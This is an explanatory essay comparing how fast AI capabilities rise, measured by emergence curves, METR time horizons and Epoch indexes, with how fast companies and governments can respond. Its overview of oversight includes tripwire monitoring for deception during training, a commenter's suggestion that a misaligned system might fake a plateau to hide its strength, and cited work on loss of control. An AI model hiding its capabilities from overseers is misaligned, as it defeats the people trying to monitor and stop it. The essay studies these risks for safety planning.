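# How fast AI capabilities change compared with how fast institutions can respond

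## Why a smooth capability curve can still arrive suddenly

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities as developers train them with more computing power and better methods. Some of these abilities carry risks, and company safety teams, regulators and legislatures need time to respond. Researchers have argued for years about whether AI abilities appear in jumps or grow smoothly. That is a separate question from how much time institutions have to respond, which the usual plots of AI progress do not show.

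GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by PhD-level experts. A model that guesses among the four options gets about 25% of them right. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, gave the test to several dozen models and plotted their scores against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Below about 10^24 FLOP, most models did no better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, with no apparent jump.

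In the same table, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly, and OpenAI's o1-preview, released fifteen months later in September 2024, answered 70%. At 12 points per tenfold increase, that 37-point gain should have needed roughly a thousand times more training compute. Yet the largest run in the table with a compute estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, used less than twice GPT-4's estimated amount. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for o1, so Denain (2025) left it out of the trend in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*.

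Better methods explain part of the difference. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a Chinese model released in June 2024, scored 43% with about one-sixteenth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Researchers often account for such gains by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency. The o1 models also work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and training compute doesn't include that extra work. The compute trend was smooth and probably correct for the models in it, but a reader relying on it alone would have badly misjudged when a model would reach 70%.

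### The dispute about emergence

Plots of this kind show compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude. Plotted this way, some abilities follow an emergence curve, in which success stays near zero, or near chance, across a wide range of compute and then climbs over a narrow range.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of emergent abilities, defined as those that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict them by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2·10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word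 has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5·10^24 FLOP without the design change they had suggested.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that most of the sharpness came from the scoring. Their argument is short. Suppose that a model gets each token (a word fragment or a digit) right with probability $p$, and that the scorer gives credit only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If the errors are independent, the share of correct answers is

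$$\text{accuracy} = p^{L}.$$

For a ten-token answer, raising $p$, the chance of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 lifts accuracy from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The average number of wrong tokens falls more gradually, from 5 to 2 to 0.5. When Schaeffer and his coauthors rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens, the jump disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

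*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that the shape of the curve depends partly on chance. For that paper, researchers trained models of different sizes many times, varying the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. On tasks that require a model to handle longer inputs than it saw in training, the runs fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The researchers could produce a smooth curve by picking seeds that kept every model in one group, or a sudden jump by picking seeds that took the series from the low group to the high one.

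The all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one for judging risk. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. He adds that on at least one task, transliterating phonetic symbols, a sharp bend remains even under a continuous measure. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak compares this to an athlete training to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a small part of the training. Long tasks sharpen the effect because every step has to succeed, so an attack that needs ten steps fails if only nine of them work.

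Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported Schaeffer's view that the mirage result could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable new capabilities in larger models. The result does help with prediction, because people can extend a smooth trend, but it doesn't show how long the rise will take. Wei and colleagues plot capability against FLOP, and Schaeffer and colleagues plot it against model size, so neither set of curves shows time. A rise over one order of magnitude could take five years or five months, depending on how quickly developers build larger models and improve their methods, and the curve would look the same. The next section gives the formula for converting scale into time.

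Some evidence suggests that the missing variable adds information. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares models' training compute with their time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Time horizon correlated better with release date than with training compute, which surprised the post's author. Release date reflects improvements in method that a count of FLOP misses. The comparison lacks compute figures for several leading models, so it is only weak evidence, but it agrees with the GPQA scores.

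### Continuous growth and fast growth

The continuity of growth is easy to confuse with its speed. Growth is continuous if a capability passes through the intermediate levels rather than skipping them, however long that takes. Firearms improved continuously and slowly, from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle, over several centuries. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuous advance because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. People arguing about jumps pay too little attention to growth that is both continuous and very fast. Paul Christiano, a prominent defender of the view that AI progress is continuous, expects it to speed up greatly.

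Confusing discontinuity with speed has practical consequences because the two matter to different people. Suppose engineers plan to have each generation of AI supervise a slightly stronger one. A discontinuity could ruin this plan, since the supervisor might face a system far stronger than itself. Speed alone need not ruin it, because automated supervision might still work through the intermediate systems in order even if each exists for only a day. But a legislature works too slowly to make use of intermediate systems that last a day.

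In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far above it, by how long it lasts. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In his account, a slow takeoff gives people time to adapt and respond, while in a fast one their fate depends on preparations already made. In the fast case, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost" (quoted in the chapter summary *Superintelligence*, 2020).

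The moderate category is hard to apply because several months is plenty of time for a company to switch off a feature but very little for governments to negotiate a treaty. The same takeoff can be slow for one institution and fast for another. Writers also define the labels differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days, and slow if it took years or decades, so a six-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and fast on theirs. It seems better to state the duration and which institutions would have time to respond.

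Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, put most weight on a gap of about four orders of magnitude of effective compute between those levels, within a range from one to nine. In his model, AI speeds up its own development because more capable systems attract investment and take over part of the research. His central estimate was about three years, with systems well beyond human ability at almost all cognitive tasks within another year.

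Capability rises smoothly in this model. The only abrupt change Davidson built in is a "wakeup time", when investors realise how much AI matters and spending on training runs starts to grow faster. One reviewer of the work compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but nobody would want to ski. The three-year figure is an uncertain forecast. Many of the inputs are educated guesses, and most of the acceleration disappears if research is assumed to stall on the tasks that machines cannot do. The estimate also covers only what AI could do in principle, and leaves out the time firms need to put it to work. The model is useful here because it shows that a gradual process, with ordinary-looking assumptions about feedback, can finish within one term of a parliament.

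### What continuity gives an overseer

Smooth growth does have advantages, as AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). If capabilities grow continuously, there must be intermediate systems, such as moderately general ones or ones that have begun to deceive people but are still bad at it. People can study those systems, test safety methods on them and show them to sceptics. They probably get more than one attempt at making AI safe. Kulveit gives the example of a developer who keeps testing a large model throughout training on deception tasks that serve as tripwires. The model should not go from hopeless at deception to lethally good at it in a single training step, so the developer can see the curve steepen and then slow or halt the training.

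Kulveit says that continuity does not guarantee safety, but the argument assumes that the people watching can act before capabilities finish rising. One commenter on the post asked what practical difference there would be between a true discontinuity and a continuous improvement from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence over 24 hours. The same commenter expected people to squander two years, but thought thirty years would be very different. Another said the two kinds of transition become practically equivalent once the change gets "inside your OODA loop", a term from military theory for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

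Kulveit answered that the developer controls the pace of learning, because training runs on the developer's own machines and an overseer with a fast enough control loop can stop them, even in the 24-hour case. A system that learned so quickly would also probably have had impressive predecessors, which would have put people on guard. The first commenter objected that competition would rule out a pause, and someone else suggested that a misaligned system might fake a plateau until it was much stronger.

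Kulveit's reply is convincing for one careful developer and one training run. The people who would decide to stop the run already have the measurements and the authority, and stopping it spreads the rise in capability over more time. The reply is much less convincing for everyone else, because a regulator cannot stop a run it does not know about, and one developer's halt does not slow a rival's progress. The premise therefore has to hold separately for each party that is supposed to respond.

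GPQA scores illustrate how little time an overseer might have to respond. Suppose an overseer chose 50% on GPQA Diamond as a trigger, a level set in advance at which a response must begin, and 70% as the level of concern. (GPQA Diamond is a science test, not a measure of danger, so the numbers are only an illustration.) On the compute trend, the 20-point buffer between the two levels corresponds to nearly a fiftyfold increase in training compute. But among the models in Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first to pass 50%, in June 2024, and a score of 70% followed only twelve weeks later.

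### The stages of a response

The transition time is how long success on a task takes to rise from one stated level to another, for example from 10% to 90%. The response time is how long it takes from the first sign of a capability until a measure against its risks is in effect. The speed ratio is the response time divided by the transition time. If it is above 1, the change is over before the response takes effect.

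The emergence dispute matters here because a response begins when somebody notices the capability. In the ten-token example above, a model with $p = 0.5$ solves about one problem in a thousand. It will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems, but solve about ten on a test of 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, with enough test questions, even the small GPT-3 models scored above chance at arithmetic. A larger test or a continuous score can therefore reveal a capability earlier, with no change in the model. Earlier detection may still not show how much time is left to respond. Wei and colleagues saw a continuous measure improve in models whose accuracy was still flat, but they could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply.

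Next, people have to understand what they have noticed. A high score can come from test questions that leaked into the training data, and a real gain on a test may not carry over to harm in the world, so evaluators need to repeat the result and try the model on something closer to the actual danger. Then someone with the authority to act has to decide on a measure, usually over the objections of the people it will burden. To implement it, engineers have to build a safeguard, or an agency has to draft rules and hire people to enforce them. Even a finished rule may do nothing for a while, since legislators often schedule rules to apply long after they are adopted. The response time ends when the measure takes effect.

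These stages mostly run one after another, so a delay in any of them delays the whole response. Some can begin before the capability exists. If a company has already named its trigger, its measure and the person who must act, it has made its decision in advance and perhaps done much of the implementation. Once the capability begins to climb, the company only has to notice and understand the change, while a government that starts from nothing still has to go through all five stages.

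## Converting a curve in compute into a curve in calendar time

To turn a plot of success against compute into a plot of success against dates, one needs a single extra number, the rate at which effective compute grows. Let $x$ be the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so that each order of magnitude adds one to $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the success rate on a task. If developers multiply effective compute by a factor $g$ each year, they gain $\log_{10} g$ orders of magnitude a year. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve in time is

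$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{ds}{dx} \times \log_{10} g.$$

The number of percentage points gained per year is therefore the number gained per order of magnitude of effective compute, which the usual plots show, times the orders of magnitude added per year, which they leave out. Suppose the success rate rises 20 points per order of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the success rate rises 20 points a year. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, or 0.15 orders of magnitude, the success rate rises about 3 points a year.

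The transition time follows directly. If success needs $W$ orders of magnitude to climb from the lower level to the upper one, and growth stays constant in the meantime, the climb takes

$$T = \frac{W}{\log_{10} g} \text{ years}.$$

### A curve one order of magnitude wide

The standard S-shaped curve for a success rate is the logistic,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}},$$

where $x_0$ marks the point of 50% success and $k$ sets the steepness. Success passes 10% at $x_0 - \ln 9/k$ and 90% at $x_0 + \ln 9/k$, so the width is $W = 2\ln 9/k$, or about $4.4/k$. Setting $k$ to 4.4 gives a fairly sharp emergence curve: a model succeeds 10% of the time at some level of effective compute and 90% of the time at ten times that level.

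| Yearly growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.15 | 6.8 years |
| 3.5 times | 0.54 | 22 months |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 15 times | 1.18 | 10 months |
| 30 times | 1.48 | 8 months |

All five rows are the same curve when plotted against compute. The row for 1.4 times, which is close to a doubling every two years, is an illustration, not an estimate of how fast AI has grown.

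The other rows are closer to actual estimates, which are rough. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, without giving an error range, and cites Whitfill and colleagues for growth of three to four times a year in compute alone. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a yearly gain of 2.5 to 3.3 times from better methods, although the two figures may not cover the same years. The 15-fold row is based on somewhat faster growth, with compute rising fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The 30-fold row doubles that combined rate.

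Uncertainty at the fast end of compute growth matters less than one might expect, because the time needed depends on the logarithm of the growth rate. Going from tenfold to thirtyfold growth a year shortens the climb by only four months. A curve three times as wide takes three times as long. Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would take four years at a constant tenfold rate, a year longer than his central estimate, partly because growth speeds up along the way in his model.

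When growth varies, the climb ends once the orders of magnitude gained since its start add up to $W$. Forecasting the transition time therefore requires forecasting growth over the whole climb, and an estimate based on past growth will be wrong if developers run short of money or find a better method partway through.

The conversion can also count the same progress twice. Epoch AI's GPQA trend is 12 points per tenfold increase in raw training compute. The larger models on that plot are often newer too, so part of the 12 points probably comes from better methods. Multiplying that slope by growth in effective compute would count those methods again, so the curve and the growth rate have to use the same measure of compute.

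### The same calculation with time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the compute axis by plotting time horizons against the dates on which developers released their models. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a length, the time a skilled person needs for it. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the success rate of a model on tasks of length $\ell$ as a logistic curve in the logarithm of length, which one can rewrite as

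$$p = \frac{1}{1+(\ell/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, so the 50% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$ times as long as the 80% horizon.

This ratio determines how long it takes for success on a fixed kind of task to rise from 50% to 80%. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour completes half of eight-hour tasks. A later model that completes 80% of them has an 80% horizon of eight hours and, if the ratio stays the same, a 50% horizon of 64 hours. Going from 8 to 64 hours takes three doublings. In general, the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which equals $2/\beta$.

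Eight is a reasonable middle value for the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, though the ratio depends on the model and on how the curve is fitted. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of ten. Some alternative fits in the same post imply a ratio of about five. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the forum user tdo (2025) listed METR's results in *tdko's Shortform* as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5.

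METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days across its whole series since 2019 and 89 days for models released since 2024. The table combines the range of ratios with these two doubling times and with one of four months.

| 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Doublings from 50% to 80% success | At 196 days per doubling | At four months | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
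| 8 | 3.0 | 19 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 21 months | 13 months | 10 months |

A doubling time of four months is close to the newest figure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal puts that update's doubling time at roughly 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). At that pace, three doublings take about 11 months.

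METR's results allow a rough check on the arithmetic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, has a 50% horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, has an 80% horizon slightly above an hour. Success on one-hour tasks therefore rose from about 50% to about 80% in the ten or eleven months between the two additions. The estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, but they fit the middle of the table.

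### How abrupt the rise is

Going from 50% to 80% in a year is fast but not sudden. The contrast with the earlier example is larger when both are measured from 10% to 90%. With a ratio of eight between the 50% and 80% time horizons, the fitted curve takes about nine and a half doublings to cover that range, or a little over three years at four months per doubling. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the curve is about three orders of magnitude wide. Average success on METR's tasks therefore rises much more gradually than the sharp emergence curve in the first example, and the claim that such capabilities go from useless to reliable within months is overstated.

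The three-year figure is itself shaky. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warns that a two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons fell from about ten to below five, so the climb from 50% to 80% shrank by more than one doubling.

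Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR has no human completion times for many of the longest tasks and relies on estimates. If some tasks labelled as eight hours really take three, and others take twelve, the success rate at eight hours averages over easier and harder tasks, so the fitted curve is flatter than the true one. METR's rough correction for these errors lowers the ratio for Opus 4.6 to about six. Both problems suggest that the real transition is somewhat shorter than the standard fit implies, though it would probably still take years rather than weeks.

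Averages also hide what happens on individual tasks. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate can therefore come largely from tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. As models improve, tasks go from impossible to routine at different dates, so the average rises smoothly. For someone worried about a specific attack, the date when models can reliably carry it out matters more than the average.

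The choice of success rate matters for the same reason. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. With a ratio of eight, going from 50% to 98% takes more than eight doublings, or nearly three years at four months per doubling. An attacker who can try again after a failure may need a much lower rate. At a 20% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Attempts are often not independent, and retrying doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. Still, a capability can become useful to a persistent attacker well before a careful business would rely on it.

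All of this concerns how long a rise in capability takes, but its starting date can be much harder to determine. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or three to six months. Differences between kinds of work are far larger. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. That is a lag of five to seven doublings, or roughly two years if horizons on those tasks also double every four months.

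### Releases, sampling and progress off the compute axis

The formulas describe a continuous climb, but users see it in steps because developers release models at intervals. With tenfold growth a year and a new model every six months, each release adds half an order of magnitude. On the emergence curve that is one order of magnitude wide, if two successive models fall at equal distances on either side of the midpoint, users see success go from 25% to 75% on the day the second is released. The full climb still takes a year, and nothing unusual has happened in the laboratory.

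Something like this happened between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart two months apart. METR compared them on the six public tasks that the older model did not already complete every time. The success rate went from 0% to 100% on training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, and from 0% to 83% on symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits some data. Three other tasks rose from 25% or 50% to at least 86%, and one stayed at zero. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on these tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. Six tasks is a small sample, and METR chose them because they left room for improvement, so the results show how large a step can be on a single task, not how large steps usually are. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from about 12 hours to about 7.

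Outside evaluators also add a delay. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and that it lacks the capacity to test every important model. As of its May 2026 update, the tracker had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluator who tests every three months and takes two weeks per test can learn of a change three and a half months late, which is about a third of a ten-month climb.

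The tested model may also differ from the one in use. METR's May 2026 entry for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used an early version. Barry, in a comment on another forum post, says this version seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April. If so, the newest public time horizon a month after the launch was for a weaker model than the one customers had.

Unreleased models lengthen the delay further. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems) discusses METR's autumn 2026 investigation of Anthropic. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Faster progress became clear only with results from models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who dates a capability from its first public release has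 lost whatever time the developer spent testing it privately.

More fundamentally, some progress does not appear on the compute axis at all. For the compute trend to explain the gain from GPT-4 to o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, training compute would have had to grow about 300-fold a year, far faster than any of the growth rates above. According to Epoch AI, progress on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reinforcement learning and reasoning models such as o1 became prominent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models.

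One could count these gains as growth in effective compute, but then the growth rate would be known only afterwards. *METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning raised capabilities while using a fraction of total training compute. The paper predicts that this easy gain will run out as developers spend more of their compute on this method, and that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027. Three doublings at 3.5 months each take ten and a half months, but if the doubling time rises to seven months after the second, they take fourteen. Fox makes the opposite point in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, arguing that breakthroughs such as reasoning models are hard to anticipate and that another could shorten the doubling time again.

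Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a more recent case, METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. At twice the pace, an improvement that used to take twelve months takes six. Under METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, it would take between four and about nine months.

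That result deserves some caution. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The benchmark index behind the estimate also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports for public models is no shorter than the 89 days METR found in January. The difference could be due to the unreleased models or to the use of two different measures, and the published evidence is not enough to tell which.

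Some evidence also suggests that benchmarks exaggerate how fast models are improving at ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real projects have unclear goals and depend on other people, and METR itself found that models do worse on messier tasks. Five months of data from one company cannot establish a long-run rate, but they are a good reason to treat the transition times in the tables as estimates for self-contained technical tasks and to expect longer times for messier work. Writing a software exploit, which either works or fails, is more like METR's tasks than running an office is.

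### Setting the climb against the response

With the transition time in months, the comparison with institutions is a single division. For a response time $R$ in years,

$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{R}{T} = \frac{R \times \log_{10} g}{W}.$$

Suppose an agency needs 18 months to put a measure into effect, and the emergence curve is one order of magnitude wide. At 1.4-fold growth the speed ratio is 0.2, and the agency finishes while success is still low. At 15-fold growth the ratio is 1.8, and the agency finishes long after success has passed 90%. A company that can add a safeguard in two months has a ratio of 0.2 even at 15-fold growth, so it can have ample time to respond to a capability that emerges too fast for the agency.

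A ratio of 1 is the cutoff for responding in time only if evaluators notice the capability when it reaches 10% success. If they first notice it at 25%, three quarters of the transition time from 10% to 90% remains. If they first notice it at 50%, half remains, which is about five months on the ten-month curve. Large release steps and slow sampling both raise the success rate at which evaluators first notice a capability, so a response can come too late even when the ratio is somewhat below 1.

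Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how advanced AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control, make a similar comparison. They write the mismatch in timing as

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{capability}}$ is the typical interval between consequential changes to the systems in use, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ is the time needed to assess a change and put an adequate response in place.

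The inequality closely resembles the speed ratio, but its left-hand side is the time between one change and the next, whereas the transition time is the length of the whole climb from 10% to 90% success. Suppose a developer updates a model every two months and its safety team needs six months to respond. The inequality holds, because three updates arrive during each response. But if each update adds only one percentage point of success, the climb takes more than thirteen years, and the speed ratio is tiny. If a developer instead releases one model a year and its compute grows tenfold in that time, a single release can cover the entire one-order-of-magnitude curve. A nine-month response is shorter than the interval between releases, so the inequality fails, even though the public sees the whole transition happen in a day.

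Sienicki and Sienicki's caveat about their inequality also applies to the speed ratio. The fact that institutions are slower than the technology does not by itself show that the gap between AI capability and human control is widening. That also depends on the size of each change and the margin of safety people had at the start. Existing restrictions may cover the new behaviour. For example, if a company gives a model no access to outside networks, that limit applies to its next version without anyone drafting a new rule. A developer can also delay a release until the response is ready, which lengthens the interval on the left-hand side of the inequality.

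To show that the gap is widening, one would have to measure capability and the ability to control it on the same scale and find that capability grows faster. Sienicki and Sienicki do not calibrate such a scale. They also note that a widening gap may stay within a safe margin for some time, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. They would assess each kind of failure separately, because in a single overall score, improvements in some areas could mask inadequate protection in a critical one.

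## How fast measured capability is changing

Transition times depend on how fast capability grows. Several organisations have measured that growth, and their figures differ by a factor of two or more. The figures cover different years and kinds of work, and some include models the public has never used.

### Time horizons

METR has the longest record. To build it, METR hires skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on more than a hundred tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times. METR then has a model attempt each task six times, using software that gives it tools, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The resulting horizons fall roughly on a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against release dates, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

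METR thinks its estimates of task length are probably too high. The contractors lack background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. This affects what a two-hour horizon means but has little effect on the doubling time. If every task took half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same.

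The newsletter Understanding AI lists the length of tasks that successive models could do, measured by how long they take a programmer. The length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to o1, task length grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling roughly every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months.

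The doubling time therefore depends heavily on which years are included. The first three rows below come from METR's January 2026 table. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated the fourth from METR's data, and Faisal reported the last.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
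| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon, May 2026 | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A straight line fitted to a series that bends upward averages the slow years and the fast ones. Dropping the slow early years therefore shortens the doubling time, which explains most of the difference between the first three rows. The difference between 89 days and the later estimates of about four months is harder to explain. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had raised the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter, but over two years of growth the correction would add only about four days to an 89-day doubling time. The later estimates also include newer models, some of which are close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The four-month figures are not good evidence that progress slowed in 2026,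 because the estimates differ in too many other ways.

Doubling times estimated over short periods are especially unreliable. At 89 days per doubling, a two-year series contains about eight doublings. If the last model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, which is within METR's usual error, the doubling time calculated from the endpoints comes out between 80 and 100 days. Six months contains only two doublings, and the same error gives a doubling time between two and six months. A few new models, even impressive ones, are therefore not enough to show that the pace has changed.

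Changes to the test also affect the measured horizon. METR's tracker still gives its original estimate of 137 minutes for GPT-5, while the January table, based on a larger set of tasks, gives 214 minutes. That is an increase of more than half for the same model, equal to about two months of progress at the recent pace. METR also extended the method to nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving and, according to its *Featured Research* page, found rates of improvement generally similar to the original seven-month doubling. This is some evidence that rapid growth is not limited to software, but it does not show that the faster pace since 2024 extends to those areas.

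### Capability indexes

A capability index depends less on any single set of tasks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale, so that it can compare models that took different tests. For the mathematics index in its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

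$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If the ability of the best models rises by $r$ a year, their chance of answering a given question rises from 10% to 90% in $2\ln 9/(a_j r)$ years. Doubling $r$ halves this transition time for every question, hard or easy. A change in an index's slope therefore matters more for how quickly institutions must respond than the index's score on any particular date.

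Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, o1 about 142 and GPT-5 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167. That is a rise of 17 points in the 13 months since GPT-5, or nearly 16 points a year. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Its later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. On this index, progress sped up in 2024 and has stayed close to the faster pace since.

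To test whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. Testing the predictions guards against choosing a curve only because it is flexible enough to fit past data.

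The three measures that showed acceleration were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and the mathematics index. Across these three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend upward predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

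A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of pace. The result is still a reason to be cautious about inferring general acceleration from the three measures that did accelerate. Those three all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

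### METR's study of Anthropic

Evidence of a second, more recent acceleration comes mainly from one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to far more internal data than outside evaluators usually get. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

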